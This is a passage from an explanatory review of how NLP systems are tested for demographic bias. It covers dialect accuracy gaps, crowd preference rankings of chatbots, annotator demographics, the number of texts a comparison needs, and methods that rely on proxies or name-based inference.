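All those tools are about a decade old. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested three newer language models on multiple-choice questions. A program rewrote each question in six varieties of English by applying grammatical rules, so "She is always studying" might become "She always be studying". The answer options stayed in standard English.

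On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points lower in African American English than in standard English, depending on the model, and 3.1 to 5.6 points lower in Singaporean English. The paper's headline figure of up to 20% is calculated differently, using only the questions that a model got right in standard English. The next table gives both calculations for African American English on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

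| Model | Accuracy, standard English | Accuracy, African American English | Share of its right answers that stayed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.2% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 59.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 69.2% | 92.3% |

Gemma lost almost 16% of its right answers but gained about as many on other questions, so its accuracy didn't change. Many of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, since guessing alone gives 25%. Any rewording, even in standard English, would change some of them. The last column therefore measures how easily rewording changes a model's answers, and the fall of about two points for the stronger models is a better estimate of how much accuracy a speaker of the dialect loses on this test.

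Tests that use rule-based rewrites to imitate a dialect may underestimate how much worse models perform on it, because rules can't reproduce everything about how people write. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced *ReDial*, a set of 1,216 paired reasoning prompts for which people wrote the African American English versions. The paper reports that models did considerably worse on these versions than on rule-based rewrites. The people who rewrote the prompts also included conversational habits that grammar rules leave out.

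*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used transcripts of real interviews rather than human rewrites of somebody else's questions. The transcripts came from a corpus called CORAAL, which records each speaker's region and birth year. It also describes the interviewers, so the researchers could pick interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, because people tend to shift towards standard English with strangers.

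Models had to identify which of five grammatical features appeared in each of 100 short stretches of conversation from 48 such interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a macro F1 of 0.91 when it reasoned before answering and 0.69 when it didn't. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. The 95% confidence intervals for Gemini with reasoning (0.86 to 0.94) and GPT-4.1 mini (0.57 to 0.72) don't overlap, so 100 conversations were enough to tell those two apart.

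A model that recognises a dialect may still answer its speakers poorly, and the study had no matching conversations in standard English for comparison. When asked to continue the conversations, all the models used less African American English than the speakers did, and the version of Gemini that recognised the dialect best used the least. Whether that's a fault depends on what users want. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which speakers of the dialect liked chatbots less when the chatbots used more of its features.

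### Which chatbots people prefer

Companies train and rank chatbots partly by asking people which answers they like. These people are both annotators and authors, since they label the answers and write the prompts. Earlier collections of such feedback often recorded little about them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lists one study in which 19 of 40 participants supplied demographic details, and another in which 115 of 324 did.

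All 1,500 people in PRISM supplied demographic information. They came from 75 countries through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and half were under 35. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to adapt chatbots to individual users, reports that the original team matched 300 participants in the UK and 300 in the US to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person filled in a survey about their background, values and use of chatbots, then talked to several models and rated the replies.

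The profiles are detailed, but dividing participants by country or gender leaves some small groups. The 900 people outside the matched samples average about a dozen for each of the other countries, and 21 people (1.4%) described themselves as non-binary.

Prolific's own researchers built HUMAINE, which has far more participants but records fewer traits about them. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK and recorded their age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same three or more messages to two unnamed chatbots, and then picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers ranked 28 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

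Model rankings varied most with age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people. Participants over 55 also declared more ties than the youngest did (12.5% against 9.7%).

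Chance would move some models up or down. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or five to seven for each pair of models. Since the groups are similar in size, chance should affect age, ethnicity and politics about equally. The shifts for ethnicity and politics could be mostly noise, but the shift for age is about twice as large and probably real.

Places in a ranking also say little about how many people disagree. Petrova and colleagues calculate the ranks from a formula for the probability that a participant prefers chatbot A to chatbot B:

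P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν), where η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB)/√3

Here θ is a chatbot's overall appeal, u is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and ν sets how common ties are. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, have equal overall appeal, ν is 0.2, and η is 0.05 for younger people and −0.05 for older people. Then A beats B by 47.7% to 43.2% among younger people and loses by the same margin among older people. Their order reverses between the two groups even though fewer than five people in a hundred would choose differently. Where many chatbots are closely matched, as in the lower half of HUMAINE's ranking, small differences in taste can move a chatbot several places.

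*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a later, larger version of the data, with 174,000 votes on 33 models, but the groups have become very uneven. In the 15-model subset that the paper analyses, one ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and another cast 1,392, an average of about 13 per pair of models.

### A preferred answer can be wrong

Petrova and colleagues describe the differences between age groups as performance gaps, but their data doesn't support that description because nobody checked the chatbots' answers. An older participant who preferred Gemini may have received better information from it, or may just have liked its tone. Preference and accuracy can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but 13th on HELM, a collection of standard tests of ability.

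Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about games, a chatbot good at health questions would do well with older people even if everyone judged its answers the same way. Researchers would have to show the same conversations to people of different ages to separate taste from topic. To measure accuracy, they would need questions with known answers, worded as people in each group would word them.

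Gaps in accuracy and differences in preference need different remedies. A developer should fix a chatbot that gives speakers of one dialect more wrong answers. If younger people like chatty replies and older people don't, a tone setting might be enough, and a single ranking of chatbots can't be right for both groups.

### How many texts a comparison needs

A dataset with a field for age or gender may still have too few texts to settle anything. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model that is right on 90% of one group's texts is right on only 85% of another's. The usual standard is a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number of texts needed from each group is:

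n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.90, the middle part is 0.1275 + 0.09 = 0.2175, and the sum is about 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or roughly 680 texts per group. Smaller differences take many more:

| Accuracies to tell apart | Texts needed per group |
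|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,800 |
| 90% and 89% | about 14,700 |

The two Persian datasets with demographic fields contain 8,600 items in total. If a developer pooled them and held back a tenth for testing, a test set split equally between women and men would have 430 items for each gender. That is too few to detect a five-point gap reliably, even before dividing the items by age.

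Extra texts from a large group can't make up for having too few from a small one. Even with unlimited texts from the group at 90%, the developer would still need about 400 from the group at 85%. Several texts by the same person also count for less than the same number by different people, because a model that gets one of a person's texts wrong is likely to get others wrong too. Only texts in the class a detector is meant to find count towards its recall, so measuring recall for a rare class such as hate speech requires annotating far more texts.

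Large gaps can be detected with much less data. Blodgett and colleagues found that a parser scored 80.4% on one group and 64.0% on the other. Detecting a difference of that size takes only about 110 judgments per group, so 100 tweets from each group were enough.

Asking the same question in two dialects also greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because each question serves as its own comparison. If a model answers 7% of the questions correctly only in the original dialect and 2% only in the rewritten one, about 280 pairs are enough to detect the five-point fall in accuracy. This is a strong practical reason to use rewritten prompts, even though they are less natural than what people actually write. The method doesn't work for age or gender, because rewriting a text doesn't change who wrote it.

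### Who fills in the fields

Having the right number of texts doesn't help much if the people who disclose their traits differ from those who don't. On Trustpilot, 23% of Danish users gave their age but only 3% of French users did, so the French results on age come from the few users who were willing to share it. Hovy and Søgaard describe Trustpilot's reviewers as representative of their countries in age, gender and region, but age can be checked only for reviewers whose age is known.

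When only some users give their age, the recorded data can completely hide a gap in accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90% of reviews by younger people, whether or not they give their age. Among older people, 10% of the reviews come from users who give their age, and the model is right on 90% of those and 80% of the rest. Accuracy is then 90% for both groups where age is recorded, but 81% across all reviews by older people. This could happen if the older users who give their age are the ones who write most like younger users.

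Paying participants and asking everyone the same questions, as PRISM and HUMAINE did, avoids most gaps in demographic information. It also means the sample consists of people who sign up for paid online studies instead of people who happen to use a product. Matching participants to the census by age and ethnicity doesn't make a 70-year-old on Prolific typical of 70-year-olds, who may be much less used to typing questions into a website.

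A developer whose users fill in their own profiles can at least compare the model's accuracy on texts with and without a stated age. This requires labels for both kinds of text, but no further personal information. If the model is less accurate on texts without a stated age, the scores by age group probably overstate how well it performs. Equal accuracy is less informative, because the users who left the field blank may be a different mix of ages.

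## Studies of who labels the data

Comparing a model's errors across groups of authors requires knowing the right answers. A linguist can supply them for part-of-speech tagging, but whether a comment is offensive depends on the reader, so a dataset's annotators decide which answer counts as right.

### How a majority vote becomes the answer key

Suppose five people label a comment. Three call it harmless, and the two oldest call it offensive. Dataset makers usually keep only the majority label, so the comment is labeled harmless in the test set and a model that calls it offensive is marked wrong. A model could score 100% on such a test and still disagree with the two oldest annotators every time the other three outvoted them.

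The label also depends on whom the makers hired. If 30% of younger people and 70% of older people find the comment offensive, a majority vote has these chances of calling it offensive:

| Panel | Chance of the label "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Five younger annotators | 16% |
| Three younger and two older | 42% |
| Five older annotators | 84% |

Hiring more annotators from the same group makes a label more consistent but no closer to what other groups think. A panel of 101 younger annotators would almost certainly call the comment harmless, even if older readers disagreed.

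When annotators vote on a label, a group whose members agree with each other also has more influence on the result. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) describes earlier work on toxicity labels in which men agreed with one another more than women did, so the final labels tended to match the men's. A model trained only on the women's labels performed 1.8% better.

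Some dataset makers try to avoid the problem by giving annotators a detailed rule. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* calls this prescriptive annotation, as opposed to descriptive annotation, which invites annotators' own views. HateDay's annotation was closer to prescriptive, since its annotators practised until they agreed. A rule makes the labels more uniform, but the labels then reflect the views of whoever wrote the rule.

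### Beliefs, race, age and gender

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but didn't insult any group. The participants also answered questions about themselves and their beliefs. The table shows how some of these answers related to how offensive participants found the anti-Black posts.

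| Annotator's trait | Association with higher ratings |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 |
| Being a woman rather than a man | d = 0.32 |
| Being Black rather than White | d = 0.30 |

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in ratings that goes with the trait. This share is 26% for racist beliefs and 14% for politics. The other measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For groups of equal size, a d of 0.32 corresponds to less than 3% of the variation. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59.

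If Sap and colleagues had asked annotators only for their race and gender, they would therefore have missed most of what they could explain. The result for racist beliefs is a little circular, though, because people who deny that racism is a problem are unlikely to see much of it in a post.

In one study, Black and White annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. A second study had 173 people rate 571 posts, and conservatives found those in the dialect more offensive and more racist than liberals did. So balancing annotators by race alone might do little to stop them from marking the dialect as offensive.

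Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. For one of its four tasks, 262 annotators rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. After adjusting for the comment and the annotators' other traits, Black annotators gave ratings 0.29 points higher than White annotators, and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.49 points higher than those aged 25 to 29. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly.

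Education made no significant difference to those ratings, but college graduates rated the same emails 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high school degree did.

These differences are less certain than the paper's very small p-values suggest. The regression accounts for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter. Each person rated about 50 comments, so the regression treats one unusually strict 62-year-old's ratings as about 50 separate pieces of evidence about people in their early sixties.

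Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, tested whether men and women label differently in four datasets, which covered emotions in headlines, word similarity, sentiment, and whether a writer believes a statement. They repeatedly shuffled the annotators' genders at random and checked how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. This method treats each annotator as a unit, so many labels from one strict person aren't counted as if they came from many people.

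Men and women differed significantly only in the sentiment data, which had 1,480 annotators. Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, while women more often chose neutral or extreme ratings. The difference in the word similarity data just missed significance (p = 0.053). Men and women agreed about equally well with the combined labels, so those labels didn't favour either gender in these datasets.

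The headline data could hardly have shown a gender difference, because it had only three male and three female annotators. Six people can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so even the most lopsided result would arise by chance one time in ten. The other three tasks had hundreds of annotators each, so their results are better evidence that gender matters little for such tasks. None of the four tasks involved hate speech, where annotators may belong to the group under attack.

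### A chatbot reply that divided its raters

When only a few people label each text, it's hard to tell whether a disagreement is between groups or between individuals. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore had every rater judge each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 judgments of each conversation.

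Safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In nearly all of these, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. Because the dataset includes each person's rating, anyone can work out what a typical panel of five would have decided:

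| Five raters drawn at random from | Chance that at least three say "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| All 104 raters | 66% |
| The 25 White raters | 23% |
| The 23 Black raters | 86% |

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it isn't typical. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two groups in about four of the 350 conversations. But the history of lynching gives Black Americans an obvious reason to react differently to this one.

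Their statistical analysis of a larger set of ratings, by 252 people in the US and India, also found that some combinations of traits had effects that neither trait could explain alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Some groups are very small; the findings about Indigenous raters, for example, are based on ten people.

### Whose ratings existing labels match

Most datasets don't include information about who labelled them, but researchers can ask new people to label the same texts and see whose answers are closest to the original labels. Pei and Jurgens did this with their 1,500 comments, which came from an older dataset called Ruddit. Ruddit's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with White annotators' average ratings and about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens inferred that Ruddit's original annotators were probably mostly White.

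However, averages of few ratings are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. If α is the agreement between individual annotators (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), the average of k ratings has a reliability of roughly:

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Correlations shrink with the square root of the ratings' reliability. In POPQUORN, α was 0.29 and each comment had about nine ratings. In a sample that matches the US population, perhaps six would come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. The reliability would then be 0.71 for the White annotators' average and 0.29 for the Black annotator's single rating. A correlation of 0.66 for White annotators would fall to 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71), or about 0.42, for Black annotators with the same views. That's almost what Pei and Jurgens found, so their comparison is weak evidence of who labelled Ruddit.

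The same problem affects *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a much more international comparison based on 16,299 ratings from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The volunteers weren't paid, but they could see how their answers compared with other people's and with an AI system's. Some judged whether texts were hateful, and others judged the acceptability of 300 actions, such as "telling a woman what to do". The table shows how well different groups' average ratings of the actions matched the original dataset's labels and GPT-4's answers.

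| Group | Ratings | Correlation with dataset | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| "Confucian" countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models match Western, White, college-educated and younger people best. The Latin American figure is weak evidence for this, because Latin Americans gave fewer ratings than there were actions to judge. Even if they shared the views of people in English-speaking countries, the formula predicts that their few ratings and lower agreement would produce a correlation of 0.44 with the dataset.

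The result for language is stronger. Non-native speakers gave about seven ratings per action, enough for a fairly reliable average, and the formula predicts 0.70, but Santy and colleagues found 0.62. Some of that gap is probably a real difference in views, although people reading in a second language may also have misunderstood a few of the actions.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a more recent comparison, also found differences by region. It used models matched to three content-moderation datasets. Agreement between the models and annotators was lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

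### The ecological fallacy

Even when groups really differ, group membership may be a poor predictor of a person's views. Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people find a comment offensive. Someone who guesses a person's answer from their age will be wrong 40% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, age accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers.

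Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic traits help a model predict individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 Americans, an average of 22 each. Their basic model had a separate output layer for every annotator, so it could learn that some people were stricter than others. A second version added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. A third had the same extra layers but assigned annotators to groups at random.

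| Annotators | No groups | Real gender groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The table gives macro F1 scores multiplied by 100. Grouping annotators by gender worked no better than grouping them at random, and the other three traits gave no significant gain either. But the models already had examples of each person's labels, so the experiment shows only that traits add little to those examples. It also tested each trait separately, and used a broad range of toxic comments rather than comments that attacked the annotators' own groups.

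A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), tested combinations of traits, and also tested the model on people whose labels it had never seen. It covered five datasets, including POPQUORN and DICES, with 2,614 annotators. The team trained Llama 3 8B to predict a person's label from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, from the text plus an arbitrary ID number, or from all of these together.

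When the training data included an annotator's other labels, traits improved the predictions, but the annotator's ID improved them much more, and adding traits to the ID made no difference. For new annotators, traits hardly helped.

Traits helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and gave no consistent gain for annotators with common combinations. Four ordinary traits can be enough to single somebody out. If a dataset has only one Asian woman aged 45 to 49 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her labeling habits without learning anything about Asian women.

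These findings are compatible with real differences between groups, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They split each person's judgment into how people in general see the text, how far the person's demographic profile shifts that view, and whatever is left, which is specific to that person. In three datasets, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text. The most any trait explained was 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES.

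Averaging makes small differences between groups visible because the differences between individuals within each group cancel out. If these individual differences have variance σ², their average over n people has variance σ²/n. When 60% of a group would answer yes, a single answer has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, while the average of 100 answers has one of 4.9 points. A 20-point difference between groups is therefore obvious in the averages, even though it is easy to miss in single answers.

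The language models that Wang and colleagues tested followed this pattern. Giving a model each annotator's profile and asking it to reason about the profile's effect barely changed accuracy for individuals (58.7% to 58.8%), but it reduced the mean squared error of estimates for groups from 0.263 to 0.235, and for the whole pool of annotators from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of the gain may come from more varied answers rather than knowledge of groups. Without a profile, a model tends to repeat the same yes-or-no answer to a text, so its average is close to 0 or 1. Different profiles can produce a mixture of answers, with an average closer to that of any group whose members disagree.

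### Language models that answer as members of a group

If traits help to predict group averages, a developer might tell a language model to label texts as, say, a Black woman would, instead of recruiting annotators. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales. The researchers then compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings of real annotators from the group it was told to imitate.

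When given no profile, the models produced labels closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. Matching the number of annotators in each group reduced the racial gaps, but the ranking of the racial groups stayed the same for the models trained to follow instructions.

Adding a profile often made those models worse at representing the group it named. When they rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black person moved their ratings further from those of Black annotators. The gap grew by the equivalent of shifting 30% of the probability one step along the scale, and slightly more with the profile of a Black woman. For politeness, profiles did not make the models worse at representing minority groups.

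The models seem to have exaggerated their predictions for each group. The next table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far real annotators' offensiveness ratings were from the overall average and how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
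| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models behaved as if women were more easily offended. More detailed profiles may not help, since *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding traits to a prompt can lower a model's agreement with human labels. Occhipinti and colleagues used only English text. Larger proprietary models might do better, but a developer can't confirm that without ratings from real members of the group.

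### What separate labels still allow

Few datasets include information about the people who labeled them. Pei and Jurgens cite a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which came with detailed information about the annotators. Biester and colleagues wrote to the makers of 23 datasets whose papers didn't mention annotators' traits. Sixteen replied, and most of them had never collected this information. Without it, users can't check whether a label mainly reflects the views of young people, men or people from one country.

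Dataset makers who never asked about age or gender can still publish each annotator's labels under an arbitrary ID. Vote counts alone, like those in the Persian dataset EmoPars, are less useful. Suppose five people label 1,000 comments. They agree on 800, and on the other 200 they split three to two. A model that always sides with the majority scores 100% against the majority labels. Its agreement with individual annotators depends on who was in the minority:

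| Who was in the minority | Model's agreement with each annotator |
|---|---|
| The same two people every time | 80% for those two, 100% for the other three |
| Everyone equally often | 92% for all five |

The vote counts are identical in both cases, so developers need the IDs to see that the model consistently fails two people. IDs also let developers train models to predict disagreement. In a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, models given the annotators' IDs predicted the spread of ratings on divisive texts more accurately than models given only the text.

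The annotator IDs can't show that the two people in the minority are the oldest. Recording ages would show this, but a study would need many more than five annotators to tell whether age was the reason they disagreed.

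## Ways to test for bias when demographic fields are missing

Unlike Trustpilot, many makers of text datasets never asked authors to declare their age or gender, and EU law restricts the use of some traits, such as ethnic origin. A developer whose dataset lacks these fields can still calculate how poorly a model could be serving a group, guess the missing traits, or run tests that don't need them. These methods measure different things, and some of the best known don't measure how well a model serves authors.

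### What the average alone implies

Suppose a model is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 texts, an average error rate of 10%, and one group wrote 2,000 of the 10,000. From the average alone, the group's error rate could be anywhere from zero, if every error was on other people's texts, to 50%, if every error was on the group's texts.

In general, if e is the overall error rate and s is the group's share of the texts, the group's error rate is at least (e + s − 1)/s, or zero if that is negative. It is at most e/s, or 100% if that is larger. With an overall error rate of 10%, the limits are:

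| Group's share of texts | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

The overall error rate limits the majority's error rate to a fairly narrow range but barely limits a small group's. It becomes more informative as models improve. If it is 1%, a group that wrote a fifth of the texts can't have an error rate above 5%, though a group that wrote 1% of them could still have one of 100%.

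### Narrowing the limits with a second dataset

A developer can often improve a bias test by using a proxy, a recorded fact that stands in for an unrecorded trait. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) worked out how much a proxy can reveal. Their method combines a dataset containing the model's results and the proxy with another, such as a census, containing the proxy and the trait. It doesn't require matching individuals between the two.

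The method applies the same reasoning as before to each value of the proxy separately, then adds up the results. Take the 10,000 texts again, and imagine that authors state their region and that a survey gives the share of older people in each region:

| | Texts | By older people | Errors | Errors on older people's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region X | 2,000 | 1,800 | 500 | 300 to 500 |
| Region Y | 8,000 | 200 | 500 | 0 to 200 |
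| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 to 700 |

Younger people in region X wrote only 200 texts, so at least 300 of the 500 errors there must be on older people's texts. The error rate is therefore between 15% and 35% on older people's texts and between 3.75% and 8.75% on younger people's. Without knowing anybody's age, the developer has shown that the model's error rate is at least six percentage points higher on older people's texts.

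Real regions contain people of mixed ages, so region is an imperfect proxy for age. Kallus and colleagues proved that unless a proxy predicts either the trait or the result almost perfectly, even unlimited data can't reveal the exact gap between groups without further assumptions. They used county and income as proxies for race in 14,903 US mortgage applications and calculated ranges for the gaps in approval rates. Every range contained the true gap, which they knew because the applicants had stated their race. But every range also contained zero, and adding income to county hardly narrowed them.

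A second trial used data on 4,891 patients to test an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The proxies were genetic variants that affect the right dose and also differ in frequency between ethnic groups. This time the ranges were narrow enough to show that Asian patients who needed a high dose were less likely than others to be recommended one. The facts in a typical user profile are weaker proxies, closer to a person's county than to a genetic variant, so a developer working with text should expect wide ranges.

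The two datasets also have to describe similar people. If a first name is equally common among men and women in the census, most X users with that name would probably still be men, because more men than women use X. The limits a developer calculates from the census share might then not contain the true value.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tested how much such mismatches matter. Their program calculates the gap for each way the variables in two datasets could fit together. The resulting range contained the true value in all 25,000 simulated cases, although the two datasets disagreed to some extent in 96% of them. They also suggest using the average of the possible gaps as an estimate. This estimate was almost exactly right on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is too much for most audits. The simulations used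 only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as variables are added.

### Guessing traits from names

Most researchers want a single number instead of a range, so they guess each author's traits and treat the guesses as facts. They usually guess gender from first names. In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) tested three popular tools on the names of 11,999 marathon runners from 137 countries who had stated their gender when they entered. The table gives each tool's error rate, including the few names it couldn't classify.

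| Tool | All runners | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| genderize.io | 8.0% | 2.4% | 17.3% |
| Gender API | 8.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |

NamSor, the best of the three tools, was wrong about the gender of 23% of Chinese runners. Many Chinese names suit both sexes, and names written with different characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet.

The best tool for inferring gender from names may differ between populations. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that genderize.io was right on 95% of 200 Persian names checked by hand, and NamSor on 86%. Both scored about 98% on English names.

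Published accuracy figures may also be too high because researchers can't test a tool on people whose gender they don't know. In *Inferring gender from first names*, a 2024 test on cancer trial authors, the researchers couldn't determine the gender of 18% of them. Hyphenated Asian names made up 44% of that group and 4% of the rest, so the test left out many of the hardest names to classify.

Gender tools that offer only "male" and "female" misclassify every non-binary person. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* compared the guesses of several tools with what 19,924 scholars said about themselves. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) reports that every gender tool in that survey misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents, and that the best one misclassified 43% of Chinese women. Name-based tools can also fail transgender people.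 *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of inferring demographics from names, says that three of its authors are trans and expect that common tools can't interpret their names.

### Guessing from profiles and from the text

Social media users, unlike marathon runners, don't have to use their real names. In *Beyond names*, Fränti, Järviö and colleagues tried several clues to gender on 343,149 Twitter accounts, mostly from the US, the UK and Australia. They measured accuracy against students' judgments of a small sample of the accounts.

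| Clue | Accounts labelled | Accuracy | Women among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 44% | 72% | 43% |
| Words such as "mother" in the profile | 6% | 82% or 84% | 46% |
| Stated pronouns, such as "she/her" | 3% | 96% | 63% |
| M3, a machine-learning tool | 63% | 65% | 38% |
| M3, only when at least 95% confident | 28% | 79% | 26% |

Labels inferred from names were correct for 72% of the accounts that could be labeled this way, far below the 91% to 95% that the tools achieved on runners. Part of the difference may come from mistakes by the students, who were also guessing.

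Stated pronouns are the most reliable clue to gender and can identify non-binary users, but very few users state them, and those who do aren't typical. Women made up 63% of the accounts labelled using pronouns and 35% of those labelled by the students. A developer who compared a model's errors on "she/her" and "he/him" accounts would have good labels, but the result might not apply to the other 97% of users.

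Software can also guess traits from the writing itself, as a classifier did for the gender of Amazon reviewers. O'Connor, Golder and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of Twitter users in *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age* (2024) and found accuracies of 51% to 97% for gender and 43% to 86% for age. The studies used different test sets, languages and age bands, so these ranges are a poor guide to the accuracy a new project would achieve. Of the 44 studies that built their own gender classifier, 41 used only "male" and "female", and the other three added only a category for organisations or brands.

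General language models can recognize names from all over the world, but that doesn't fully solve the problem of inferring race from names. Pipal and colleagues gave several models the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or answered "Unknown" for half of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those it classified. An older tool called pyethnicity was right about 90.0% of that same group. Haiku looked more accurate than pyethnicity overall only because it had skipped the hard names. The models tested were small or inexpensive, and a stronger one might recognize more names, but no model can infer a trait that a name doesn't indicate.

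### Why wrong guesses usually shrink a gap

The effect of wrong guesses on a measured gap is easy to derive if the mistakes are unrelated to how well the model does. Let a and b be the model's true error rates on texts by groups A and B. Let p be the share of texts the tool assigns to A that are really by A's members, and q the same share for B.

1. The texts assigned to A are a mixture, so their error rate is pa + (1 − p)b.
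2. The error rate of those assigned to B is qb + (1 − q)a.
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives (p + q − 1)(a − b).

If p and q are the shares of guesses that are right for each of the two groups, the measured gap is p + q − 1 times the true gap. When 80% of the guesses are right for each group, the factor is 0.6, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. When p + q is 1, the guesses carry no information and the measured gap is zero.

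A tool's advertised accuracy can be misleading here, because p and q also depend on the sizes of the groups. If a tool correctly classifies 90% of each group and A makes up 10% of authors, then among 1,000 authors it correctly assigns 90 of A's 100 members to A, but it also assigns 90 of B's 900 members to A. So p is only 50%, while q is about 99%. The factor is 0.49, which means the measured gap is about half the real one.

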